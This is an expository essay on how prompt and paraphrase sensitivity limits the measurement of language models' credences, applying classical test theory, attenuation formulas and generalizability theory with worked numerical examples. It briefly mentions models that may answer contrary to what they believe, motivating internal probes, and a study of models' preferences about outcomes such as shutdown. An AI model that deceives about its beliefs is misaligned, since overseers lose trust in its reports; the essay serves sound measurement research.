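# Prompt and paraphrase sensitivity as a limit on measuring what language models believe

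## What it means to measure a language model's belief reliably

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Researchers often want to measure how strongly such a model believes a proposition, for instance to check whether it is honest or to decide how far to trust an answer. The result depends partly on details of the measurement procedure that have nothing to do with the proposition. Psychologists had the same problem when testing people, and their theory of measurement error applies to language models with a few changes.

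Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question in three wordings, each time telling it to answer with a number from 0 to 1. The model answers 0.92 to "What is the probability that Mount Kenya is higher than Mont Blanc?", 0.81 to "How likely is it that Mount Kenya is higher than Mont Blanc?", and 0.64 to "How probable is the claim that Mount Kenya is higher than Mont Blanc?" The model has not changed between the questions, so which of the three numbers is its credence?

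A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish a credence from a belief about chances. For example, someone with a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France believes it very strongly, which is different from believing there is a 99 percent chance of it. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean this literally, as a claim about a state inside the model that helps explain its behaviour.

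A belief instrument is a fixed procedure that takes a model and a proposition and returns a number, which the researcher interprets as the model's credence. The prompt, answer format and sampling settings are all fixed. If the researcher applies a classifier to the model's internal activations, the layer and the classifier's training data are fixed too.

### Four kinds of reading

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence and record the number it writes, called the stated probability. The model writes this number as a string of tokens, which it normally samples at random from its output distribution. So, as Keeling and Street point out, even a model that has a credence reports one of several numbers it could have reported. Researchers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but then they don't see the other answers.

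A token probability comes from the output distribution directly. In the simplest version the researcher asks "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and takes the probability of "Yes" as the next token. This comes out too low, because the model can also agree with "sure" or "indeed", and because some of the probability goes to replies that neither agree nor disagree. Hofweber and colleagues therefore put the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all assenting answers, as(p), and of all dissenting answers, ds(p), and define

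cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If assenting responses have a total probability of 0.56, dissenting responses 0.14 and all other responses 0.30, the credence is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.14) = 0.80. They suggest using only "yes" and "no" may be a good enough approximation in practice.

Keeling and Street reject this kind of rule because it discards "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the proposition just as "yes" does. They also see no obvious way to combine a 70 percent probability of "Yes" and a 12 percent probability of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers on purpose, so that they can ask separately whether a model hedges as much as its credence warrants. They couldn't do this if the credence already included the hedges. That seems a fair defence of the definition, but the definition has a practical drawback. A model that puts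 0.04 on assent and 0.01 on dissent also gets a credence of 0.80, even though those answers account for only 5 percent of its distribution.

The probability of an answer is also different from the probability of the sentence that expresses the proposition. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a work on comparing models across languages, argues that paraphrases carry different amounts of information, so there is no theoretical reason for a model to give them similar probabilities. A sentence with rare wording can get a low probability whether or not its claim is true. Even a distribution over candidate answers may be only weakly related to uncertainty about the world. In one test in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), the entropy (spread) of the raw candidate probabilities had a correlation of about −0.001 with the entropy of the exact posterior,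 the correct distribution given the evidence. Calibration raised the correlation to 0.742.

Researchers can also estimate a model's credence by asking it the same question many times and counting its answers. In Keeling and Street's examples, if the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 independent runs, researchers infer a credence of about 0.95. If it names him in 40, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, they infer a credence of about 0.40 in Fincher. The main worry, which Keeling and Street also raise, is that the counts depend on the temperature, a setting the user chooses. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 1, it gives them 0.90 and 0.10 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.63 and 0.37 at temperature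 2, so the same model could seem 90 percent sure or 63 percent sure. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the whole distribution. They add that nobody has yet explained why, even with these settings, the spread of answers should track a credence. For single-token answers, the frequencies under these settings converge on the token probabilities as the number of runs grows, so counting answers gives the same result as reading the probabilities directly.

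The fourth kind of instrument is the probe, a classifier that uses a model's internal activations instead of its answers, here to separate true statements from false ones. Researchers run statements of known truth value through the model, record the activations at some layer, often at the last token, and train the classifier on them. For a new statement, the probe returns a number between 0 and 1. It receives only the activations, not the text, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. Probes are attractive partly because a model might answer contrary to what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues concede that their definition covers only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that has learned to lie.

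### The true score

Classical test theory, the oldest body of theory about error in psychological tests, treats every reading as a sum. For a proposition p and a wording w,

X(p,w) = T(p) + E(p,w),

where X is the reading, T the true score and E the error. The true score is the average reading over all the conditions that the researcher accepts as equivalent. The three readings about Mount Kenya average 0.79, which makes their errors +0.13, +0.02 and −0.15, although with only three wordings 0.79 is itself just an estimate of T. On this view all three numbers are noisy readings of one quantity, and none has a special claim to be the credence.

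Keeling and Street also object that a rule tying credence to one question privileges that wording arbitrarily, since a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Averaging over wordings partly meets this objection because it privileges neither question. Keeling and Street accept that some method of this sort might work, but they want an independent reason to think it would capture a model's credence, and averaging does not itself provide one.

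A true score is the expected value of a measurement over replications. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, the chapter on the subject in a standard handbook, rule out the "platonic" reading, on which it is the real value of the thing under study. No definition of a replication is universally correct, so the investigator decides what may vary. The textbook chapter *Reliability* calls the term something of a misnomer because averaging cancels random errors but not persistent ones, so any flaw in the instrument passes into the true score. If a model gives a number that is 0.2 too low whenever someone asks it for one, its true score is also 0.2 too low.

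An average is not the right summary for every purpose. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) presents a method for multiple-choice tests that takes the highest probability over several paraphrases of each answer, because the aim is to find out whether the model knows the fact in any form. The maximum would be a poor measure of credence. It would put Mount Kenya at 0.92, and the highest readings for a claim and its negation can easily add up to more than 1.

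### Reliability as a ratio

Reliability is the share of the variance in readings that comes from differences in true score:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

The second form holds because T is an average, so the errors for each proposition average to zero. They therefore cannot correlate with the true scores, and the two variances add. If the standard deviation is 0.30 for the true scores of a set of propositions and 0.15 for the errors, reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0225) = 0.80.

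Variance is calculated over a population, such as the pupils who take a school test. Researchers who study language models have not settled on what that population should be. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the use of psychological tests on models, finds that some researchers treat one model as a population of responses to varied prompts, while others treat it as a single individual and check how stable its answers are. Researchers measuring credences normally compare many propositions within one model. A reliability of 0.80 then means that 80 percent of the variance in the readings reflects differences between those propositions for that model, and the figure does not apply to a comparison of several models on one proposition.

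*Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) describes reliability as the consistency of scores across occasions, editions of a test and raters. The first two have close counterparts here. Test-retest reliability is agreement between readings when the same model is given the same prompt again. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between readings from different prompts meant to be equivalent. The invented numbers below show how much the two can differ. They are one model's stated probabilities for five propositions, in two runs of the first wording about Mount Kenya and one run of the third.

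| Proposition | First wording, run 1 | First wording, run 2 | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Kenya is higher than Mont Blanc | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Lake Baikal lies in Mongolia | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| The Danube flows through Belgrade | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Bolivia has more inhabitants than Paraguay | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

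The two runs of the first wording correlate at 0.99, which is excellent test-retest reliability, but the first run and the third wording correlate at 0.55. A researcher who had only repeated the prompt would have thought the instrument nearly free of error. The problem is worse with token probabilities. The same model computes the same distribution from the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences, so test-retest reliability is close to 1 by construction and provides almost no information.

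Ye and colleagues report that language models often show high internal consistency on multiple-choice personality tests, with Cronbach's alpha (a measure of agreement among the items of one test) above 0.8, but have low parallel-forms reliability because they are sensitive to the prompt. Lee and Harris explain more generally that a coefficient usually overestimates reliability when it leaves out a source of error.

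A reliable instrument is not necessarily valid. Validity is the extent to which an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure, and researchers often express it as a coefficient, the correlation between the instrument's readings and a criterion they ought to track. Suppose a probe responds to how familiar a claim's subject is. It returns 0.9 for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in all ten wordings, yet the same model writes Canberra every time a user asks where to send a letter to the Australian parliament. If the probe does this across a whole set of claims, its readings are highly reliable but have little to do with what the model relies on. Lee and Harris explain that this kind of bias can lower validity without lowering reliability. Where the bias differs from one proposition to the next, it even counts as true-score variance and raises the reliability coefficient. Low reliability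 does limit validity, however, because random error limits how high a validity coefficient can go.

### Stability and belief

A measurement can be reliable without measuring a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state of a model should meet to count as belief-like. Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on matters where the model ought to be right. Coherence requires them to respect logic and the probability axioms, to extend to compound sentences, and to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning. Uniformity requires a single way of decoding the state to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people's characters. Use requires the model to draw on the state when it produces text, which researchers can test by altering the activations and checking whether the answers change accordingly. All four standards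 come in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more sense it makes to treat it as a belief.

Stability under rewording is only one part of coherence, the second standard, so it is a much weaker requirement than the four standards together. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that even full coherence is too weak to pick out belief, because other properties of a sentence satisfy it too, such as being something most Westerners believe. A probe that tracked that property could pass every paraphrase test. So could an instrument that returned 0.7 for every proposition, though its reliability would be undefined because its readings would have no variance. A serious test therefore also checks that the reading changes when it should. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* includes both checks. Across 24 scenarios, the measurement stayed within a preset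 margin under paraphrase in at least 93.8 percent of cases, and it moved in the expected direction when the evidence really changed. Its stability had limits, since the order of the evidence also affected it.

The formula of Hofweber and colleagues yields a number for any language model, including one trained only to predict text. Yet they argue that such a model does not in general have beliefs, because its internal states serve to fit the training data, while a model further trained for truthfulness may well have them. Both models could give equally steady readings, so steady readings alone do not show that a model has beliefs. Whether any present model has credences is an open question; Keeling and Street judge the idea plausible and the evidence inconclusive. Unstable readings would not show that a model lacks credences either, because the prompt or probe may be at fault, and a better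 one might get steady numbers from the same model.

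## Why unreliability limits validity

Random error in a set of measurements lowers their correlation with other variables. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in "The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things" (1904). Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, traces classical test theory to that paper, which introduced both the division of a score into true score and error and the use of parallel tests to estimate reliability. The problem mattered to Spearman because earlier studies had failed to find correlations between mental tests and ratings of intelligence, and he came to think that poor measurement explained more of this failure than any lack of a relationship did.

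Measurement noise makes a low correlation between a belief instrument and a criterion hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher has a model's stated probabilities for 200 propositions and wants to know whether they match how the model acts. The researcher offers the model a bet on each proposition that pays one dollar if it is true, and records the highest price the model agrees to pay. The prices are the criterion, and their correlation with the stated probabilities is the validity coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.45, the model's betting may really differ from what it states, or the two may agree closely but be measured with a lot of noise.

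### The attenuation formula

Write X for a stated probability and Y for a price. Both follow the true-score model:

X = T + E

Y = U + F

T and U are the true scores and E and F the errors, so E cannot correlate with T, nor F with U. Suppose also that E has no correlation with U or F, and that F has none with T. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances of their parts, so

Cov(X,Y) = Cov(T,U) + Cov(T,F) + Cov(E,U) + Cov(E,F) = Cov(T,U).

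Error leaves the covariance unchanged, but it makes both sets of readings more spread out. Since the reliability of X, written rel(X), is Var(T)/Var(X), the standard deviation of the readings is SD(X) = SD(T)/√rel(X), and the same holds for Y. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, which gives

Corr(X,Y) = Cov(T,U) / (SD(X) × SD(Y)) = Corr(T,U) × √(rel(X) × rel(Y)).

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures, an effect called attenuation. If the stated probabilities and the prices both have a reliability of 0.80, the attenuation formula reduces a true-score correlation of 0.80 to an observed correlation of 0.80 × √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.64.

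Two studies of the same relationship can find different correlations because their measures differ in reliability. Schmidt and Hunter (1999), in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, imagine two researchers who each test 3,000 people on perceptual speed and general mental ability. One finds a correlation of 0.45 and the other 0.30, a gap too large to be chance in samples of that size. The true scores correlate at 0.50 in both studies, but the first researcher used scales with a reliability of 0.90 and the second used short scales with a reliability of 0.60. Two teams that measure the same model with different prompts could disagree for the same reason.

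Merely adding observations does not remove the difference, as the statistician Udny Yule pointed out in his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. In the betting example, each observation is a proposition, so measuring ten thousand propositions once each would give a very precise estimate of a correlation that is too low.

### The square-root bound

The correlation of the true scores cannot be more than 1, and neither can the reliability of the criterion. With both at 1, the attenuation formula gives the largest correlation an instrument can have with anything:

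Corr(X,Y) ≤ √rel(X).

A validity coefficient therefore cannot exceed the square root of the instrument's reliability. Revelle's textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* derives the same quantity by correlating the readings, X, with their true scores, T. The covariance of X and T is Var(T), so their correlation is Var(T)/(SD(X) × SD(T)) = SD(T)/SD(X), which is the square root of the reliability. Even if a criterion correlated perfectly with the true scores, it would correlate with the readings only as strongly as the true scores do.

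Reliability is also the correlation between two parallel readings. Both contain error, and each contributes a factor of √rel(X), so their correlation is rel(X). When the criterion is free of error, only the instrument contributes a factor, so the limit is √rel(X), which is higher than the reliability itself. An instrument with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate with a perfect criterion at up to √0.40 ≈ 0.63.

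| Reliability of the instrument | Highest correlation with a perfectly reliable criterion | Highest correlation with a criterion of reliability 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

If stated probabilities and betting prices measured exactly the same thing, but each had a reliability of 0.70, they would correlate at only 0.70. A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities might take this as evidence that the two measure partly different things.

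In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Lin (2027) applies the bound to language models. Lin gives the example of a hypothetical personality inventory with a test-retest reliability of 0.40, which could correlate at no more than about 0.63 with a perfectly reliable criterion. Lin judges that the reliability of many current measurements of language models is well below 0.70 to 0.90, the usual benchmarks for established tests of people. For comparison, the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire, has a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it after eight weeks, so its limit is between 0.87 and 0.92.

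Lin also states the traditional principle that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. This holds for shared variance but not for the coefficients themselves. Readings with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate with the criterion at up to 0.63, and a correlation of 0.63 means that they account for 0.63², or 40 percent, of the variance in the criterion.

The limit also depends on which reliability coefficient the researcher uses. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, so its test-retest reliability is nearly perfect and the limit is close to 1. Lin warns that the settings with the highest reliability may be the least representative of how the model behaves in ordinary use. In the previous section's invented readings for five propositions, two runs of one wording correlated at 0.99, which gives a limit above 0.99, and two different wordings correlated at 0.55,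 which gives a limit of 0.74. If the researcher wants to measure something that doesn't depend on phrasing, variation between wordings is error, so 0.74 is the relevant limit.

### What the bound assumes and what it leaves open

The derivation assumes that three covariances are zero, and a researcher who uses the bound should be able to defend each assumption. Suppose one wording lowers the stated probability for claims about obscure subjects, and the model also pays less for bets on those subjects. In a study that uses only that wording, the errors in the stated probabilities correlate with the criterion's true scores and raise the observed correlation. Errors in the prices could correlate with the true scores of the stated probabilities in the same way. The errors in the two measurements may also correlate with each other, for instance because the measurements share part of a prompt, and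 the observed correlation can then exceed the bound.

Spearman reports that early critics accepted his formula for truly accidental errors but argued that in psychology a second measurement often differs from the first because practice or fatigue has changed the person. Practice and fatigue do not affect a model that gets each question in a fresh conversation. But if the researcher asks all the questions in one conversation, the earlier answers become part of the text that the model continues. Lin notes that this can make later answers agree with earlier ones even if a superficial feature of the prompt produced the first answer.

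The derivation also depends on how the true score, T, is defined. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* uses the sexing of young chickens as an example. A chick is male or female, so every mistake is towards the other sex and the errors do not average to zero. The same problem arises if a researcher treats a probe's output as a noisy reading of a claim's truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Errors can then only be negative on true claims and positive on false ones, so they correlate with the truth value and the derivation fails. It works if T is the probe's average reading for the claim, and the truth value can still serve as the criterion.

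Even when the assumptions hold, an instrument with a consistent bias may have validity far below the limit set by its reliability. In Lin's example, a model might reliably score as agreeable or risk-averse because such answers are typical of its training data. A probe with a reliability of 0.95 could correlate at 0.97 with what the model acts on, or not correlate with it at all.

Higher reliability does not always bring higher validity. According to *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen discovered in 1945 that raising reliability lowers validity under certain conditions. Something similar could happen with prompts. If a researcher replaces ten varied wordings with ten near-copies of one, the readings will agree more, but their average will depend more on the quirks of that one wording.

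A low limit on validity, like unstable readings in general, doesn't show that the model has no belief. Averaging over several wordings raises the limit without changing the model. Reliability can also be low simply because the propositions hardly differ in true score.

### Errors in scores, decisions and comparisons

Many uses of a credence involve no correlation at all. Researchers often grade probabilities by their squared error, (X − o)², where o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Substituting X = T + E and averaging over independent errors with a mean of zero gives

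expected squared error = (T − o)² + Var(E).

Error with a standard deviation of 0.10 adds 0.10² = 0.01 to the expected squared error. For a true claim with a true score of 0.80, the expected squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.05, a 25% increase. Two models with identical true scores can get different grades just because one is more sensitive to wording.

Measurement error is more likely to reverse a result when the true score is near the decision threshold. Suppose a monitoring system treats every reading above 0.50 as a belief, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. A proposition with a true score of 0.55 will read below 0.50 about 31 percent of the time, and two independent readings of it will fall on opposite sides of the threshold about 43 percent of the time. With a true score of 0.70, only about 2 percent of readings will fall below 0.50. The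 harm therefore depends on how many propositions lie near the threshold, which a correlation doesn't measure.

Extreme readings also tend to be further from the mean than the true scores are. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* uses the same model to derive the best linear prediction of a true score, which is the overall mean plus the reliability times the reading's distance from that mean. If the mean is 0.50, the reliability is 0.40 and one claim gets a reading of 0.92, the prediction is 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.67. A researcher who picks the claims a language model seems surest of should expect lower readings after rephrasing the questions.

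Measurement error reduces the effect sizes observed in experiments. A researcher might supply evidence for one group of propositions but not for a comparable group, then compare the stated probabilities. The standardized difference between the groups is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. According to *A standard for test reliability in group research*, error multiplies the true standardized difference by the square root of the reliability, so with a reliability of 0.40 a true difference of 0.80 appears as 0.51. A larger sample can make up for the lost power to detect a difference, but the estimate of its size stays too low.

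When a researcher predicts an outcome from several noisy measurements at once, the direction of the distortion is no longer predictable. Schmidt and Hunter describe a study of job performance in which tests of specific aptitudes, such as verbal and spatial ability, seemed to improve predictions based on general mental ability. After the researchers corrected for measurement error, the specific aptitudes added nothing.

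A comparison of belief instruments could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a probe and a stated probability measure the same true score, each with reliability 0.50 and independent errors, and a researcher uses both to predict a criterion that equals that true score. Each gets a standardized regression weight of 0.47. The researcher might conclude that the probe measures something the stated probability doesn't, when both are noisy measures of the same quantity.

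### Correction for attenuation

If the reliabilities are known, the attenuation formula also works in reverse:

Corr(T,U) = Corr(X,Y) / √(rel(X) × rel(Y)).

This is the correction for attenuation. It gives Schmidt and Hunter's two researchers the same correlation, since 0.45/0.90 and 0.30/0.60 both equal 0.50. If the model's stated probabilities and betting prices each have a reliability of 0.50, their correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, so most of the apparent disagreement between them is noise. David Kenny's notes on the method, *Standard Formulation*, describe the corrected value as essentially a forecast of the correlation with infinitely many items. For a language model, this would mean averaging over an unlimited number of wordings and runs.

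The corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, cites a study of 488 sixth-graders in which two questionnaires about self-concept correlated at 0.57 and had reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55. The correction gives 0.57/√(0.56 × 0.55) = 1.03.

Schmidt and Hunter attribute corrected correlations above 1 to sampling error or to the wrong reliability coefficient. If two measures have perfectly correlated true scores, sampling error will push about half of the corrected values above 1. The coefficient is wrong if, for instance, a researcher correlates two halves of a test and uses the result as the reliability of the whole test. That result is the reliability of a test half as long, so it is too low and makes the correction too large.

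The equivalent mistake with a language model is to average the results of ten wordings and then correct for unreliability using the correlation between single wordings. Suppose the average correlates at 0.75 with a perfect criterion and single wordings correlate with each other at 0.40. Dividing 0.75 by √0.40 gives 1.19, which is impossible for a correlation. The average of ten such wordings has a reliability of about 0.87, and dividing by √0.87 instead gives a corrected correlation of 0.80.

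Chance alone can produce a corrected correlation above 1 in a small sample, so Schumacker goes too far in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* by taking such a value as a sign that the errors are not random. In a large sample, a value well above 1 does suggest an unsuitable coefficient or errors that the two measurements share. Schumacker agrees with Schmidt and Hunter that the impossible value should be replaced with 1.0, but researchers who do this should also report the original figure, since it may be the only visible sign of a problem.

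Corrected correlations are also less certain than they look. The usual confidence interval treats the reliabilities as known, although researchers estimate them from samples as well. Moss adds their uncertainty to the standard error:

SE² = s²/(r₁ × r₂) + (c²/4) × (s₁²/r₁² + s₂²/r₂²),

where c is the corrected correlation, s is the standard error of the observed correlation, and r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities, with standard errors s₁ and s₂. For the 200 propositions in the betting example, s is about 0.057. If both reliabilities have a standard error of 0.06, the 95 percent interval around 0.90 runs from 0.63 to 1, after cutting off impossible values. The usual interval would start at 0.68.

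The difference can be much larger. In one set of Moss's simulations, the data were not normally distributed, the true correlation was 0.90 and the reliabilities were 0.60. The usual 95 percent interval contained the true value in only 52 to 82 percent of runs, depending on the sample sizes, while Moss's interval contained it in 87 to 92 percent. Low reliabilities magnify every error in the estimates, and *Standard Formulation* advises against correcting at all when reliabilities are low.

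Schumacker, summarizing a 1996 paper by Paul Muchinsky, points out that correction doesn't improve the quality of the measures or their predictive power. If a company wants to use stated probabilities to predict which bets a model will take, the relevant figure is the uncorrected 0.45, because the company will be using the noisy readings. The corrected 0.90 helps show whether a weak correlation comes from noise or from a real difference between the two quantities.

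## Deciding which changes of prompt should leave the reading unchanged

An instrument's reliability is undefined until the researcher decides which conditions count as equivalent. Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, makes this decision explicit. The researcher lists the features of the measurement that may vary, called facets, and specifies which versions of each are acceptable. The average reading over all acceptable combinations is the universe score, which replaces the true score of classical theory. The theory also splits classical theory's single error term into a share for each facet, as *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) explains.

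Which changes should leave the reading unchanged depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares the safety of models that run inside different scaffolds, the software that manages a model's prompts and tools. It varies the scaffold because the question is whether a model would keep its position under another one. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, leaves out the way researchers split their data for testing, since scoring systems in ordinary use have no such split. Likewise, a claim that a model believes p should hold under a new system prompt, but a claim about what a support assistant believes as currently set up only has to hold under its current system prompt.

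### The candidate facets

| Facet | A shift is error when | A shift may be a proper response when |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | the versions make the same claim and give the same evidence | one version changes the claim or adds evidence |
| Negation | the readings for a claim and its negation don't add up to 1 | the two sentences could both be false |
| Answer order | only the positions of the options change | an option refers to the others, like "none of the above" |
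| Option labels | the labels are arbitrary, like A and B | the labels carry meaning, like the numbers on a rating scale |
| Format | both formats ask for the same quantity equally precisely | one format is coarser or asks for something else |
| System prompt | it changes only the tone or layout | it supplies information or assigns a role |
| Surrounding conversation | the earlier text has no bearing on the claim | the earlier text contains evidence |
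| Sampling run | the researcher takes one sampled answer as the credence | never, though the spread is itself the reading when the researcher counts answers |
| Model version | the weights are the same and only the hosting differs | the weights differ, so it is another model |

Negation is the only facet on the list where the reading should change. If a model gives 0.80 to "Mount Kenya is higher than Mont Blanc" and 0.35 to "Mount Kenya is not higher than Mont Blanc", the second answer implies 0.65 for the original claim, 0.15 below the direct answer. But adding "not" doesn't always produce a logical negation. Someone who thinks either policy would be acceptable can reject both "The state should subsidize opera" and "The state should not subsidize opera", so credences of 0.30 and 0.40 in the two statements would be coherent.

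Some differences between answers in different formats are just rounding. A model with a credence of 0.83 has to answer 0.75 if the only choices are 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which studies how language models score texts, has a design that would help here. It compares pairs of rating scales that differ in only one respect: the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether the scale is ordinal or continuous, or the sign of its numbers. A researcher who changes all three at once can't tell which one changed the answer.

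Prompt formats can also measure different quantities. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes relevant to the welfare of AI systems, such as shutdown. One format asked for a choice between two outcomes, and another looked for the cost at which a model stopped collecting points. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. For the other five, Hung attributes 87.6 percent of the variance that distinguished the models to changes in how they ordered the outcomes across formats, and 12.4 percent to an ordering that all the formats shared. In simulated data with no format effect, the first share rarely exceeded 36.5 percent. The study measured preferences rather than beliefs, and even a perfectly consistent model might order outcomes differently in the two formats described, so the 87.6 percent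 is not all error. Still, a researcher who has used one format has little reason to assume that another would give a similar ordering.

A system prompt or earlier conversation should generally change the reading only if it contains relevant evidence. If a user pastes in a survey report that gives the height of Mount Kenya, the model's credence about the height should move, and the new reading is a credence given that report. Earlier questions about pasta recipes should leave that credence unchanged. The acceptable conditions should exclude prompts that tell the model to play a flat-earther, because its answers then describe the character.

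Random sampling and changes in wording both make a model's answers vary, so their effects are easy to confuse. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures them separately, first using ten random seeds with one fixed prompt, then 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the spread counts as undefined instead of zero, so a model that refuses to answer doesn't look perfectly stable. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that each deployed system uses one fixed phrasing, whose quirks affect its results, and that repeated sampling never reveals those quirks.

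Model version usually shouldn't be treated as a facet, since a reading from new weights describes a new model. A provider may change the model behind a product name without notice, so researchers should record the exact version and the date.

### Building and checking paraphrases

Researchers usually get paraphrases by asking a language model for them. An alternative is back-translation, in which software translates the question into another language and back. This produces natural variation but can lose small words that matter, such as "at least" or "most". Researchers can also apply fixed grammatical rules, which makes it clear what has changed. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, did this for 239 policy statements. A language model wrote four kinds of rewrite, and the researchers checked every sentence by hand. They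 got valid passives for 194 statements but valid versions with a supporting verb ("make a request for" instead of "request") for only 122.

A person or model checking a paraphrase should look for changes in meaning and for hints about the answer. Two sentences make the same claim only if each follows from the other, so the checker should ask whether either could be true while the other is false. "Surely Mount Kenya is higher than Mont Blanc?" makes the same claim as the neutral question but suggests an answer. "Geographers now say that Mount Kenya is higher" goes further by adding evidence.

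Models can screen large sets of prompts for added evidence, but it is hard to know how well they do it. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) had two models label about 11,000 prompts, and dropped any prompt in which either model found substantive new evidence. The models agreed on 98.4 percent of labels, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. As Botas and colleagues point out, the models flagged very few prompts (0.6 and 1.5 percent), so they could agree on almost all prompts while disagreeing about the doubtful ones. A person should therefore read the flagged prompts and a sample of the rest.

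All this checking should come before anyone sees the readings. A researcher who drops a wording because its readings disagree with the others will raise the reliability coefficient without improving the instrument.

Some changes of meaning are easy to miss. Take the claim "The venue's rules let organizers request a vaccination certificate." A rewrite that puts the emphasis elsewhere is "It is a vaccination certificate that the venue's rules let organizers request." Both sentences concern the same rules, organizers and document. But the rewrite, which linguists call an it-cleft, suggests that organizers may request a certificate and nothing else. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 that the rules allow requests for a certificate, and thinks that, if they do, there is a 0.50 chance that they also allow requests for proof of identity. On the "nothing else" interpretation, its credence in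 the rewrite should be

0.80 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

A researcher who accepted the rewrite as a paraphrase would record a shift of 0.40 as error, even though the model had answered two different questions correctly. The equivalence check catches the problem because, if organizers may also ask for identity papers, the original is true and the rewrite is arguably false. Linguists disagree about whether "nothing else" is part of what an it-cleft literally means.

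Huang and colleagues classify it-clefts as meaning-preserving rewrites. In the smallest Gemma model they tested, rewrites in this class typically shifted agreement with a statement by 0.63 to 1.23 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.24 to 0.42 points from resampling. The difference is too large for sampling to explain, but some of it may be a reasonable response to what the rewrites imply.

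### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Even with good paraphrases, a reading can shift because of how the researcher scores the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature arises this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each presented in twelve prompt templates. The conventional method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model gives the listed options. For open questions, a program extracts the answer and compares it with the correct one. Hua and colleagues instead had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

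Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The reported range of 0.17 for the judged accuracies must be a slip, because twelve values with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.03.) Using the judge also raised the average correlation between two templates' rankings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. The two scoring methods gave nearly the same stability on a set of mathematics problems, where the conventional program already recognized equivalent expressions.

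This is good evidence about accuracy on a benchmark, but accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as when a new template turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73 percent of the questions, the answer was right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. The figure was 52 percent for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They take this as a sign of stability, but for about a quarter of all the questions, some change of template altered whether the answer was correct. Those changes matter because belief measurement is about individual propositions. A credence can also fall from 0.90 to 0.60 without changing the answer.

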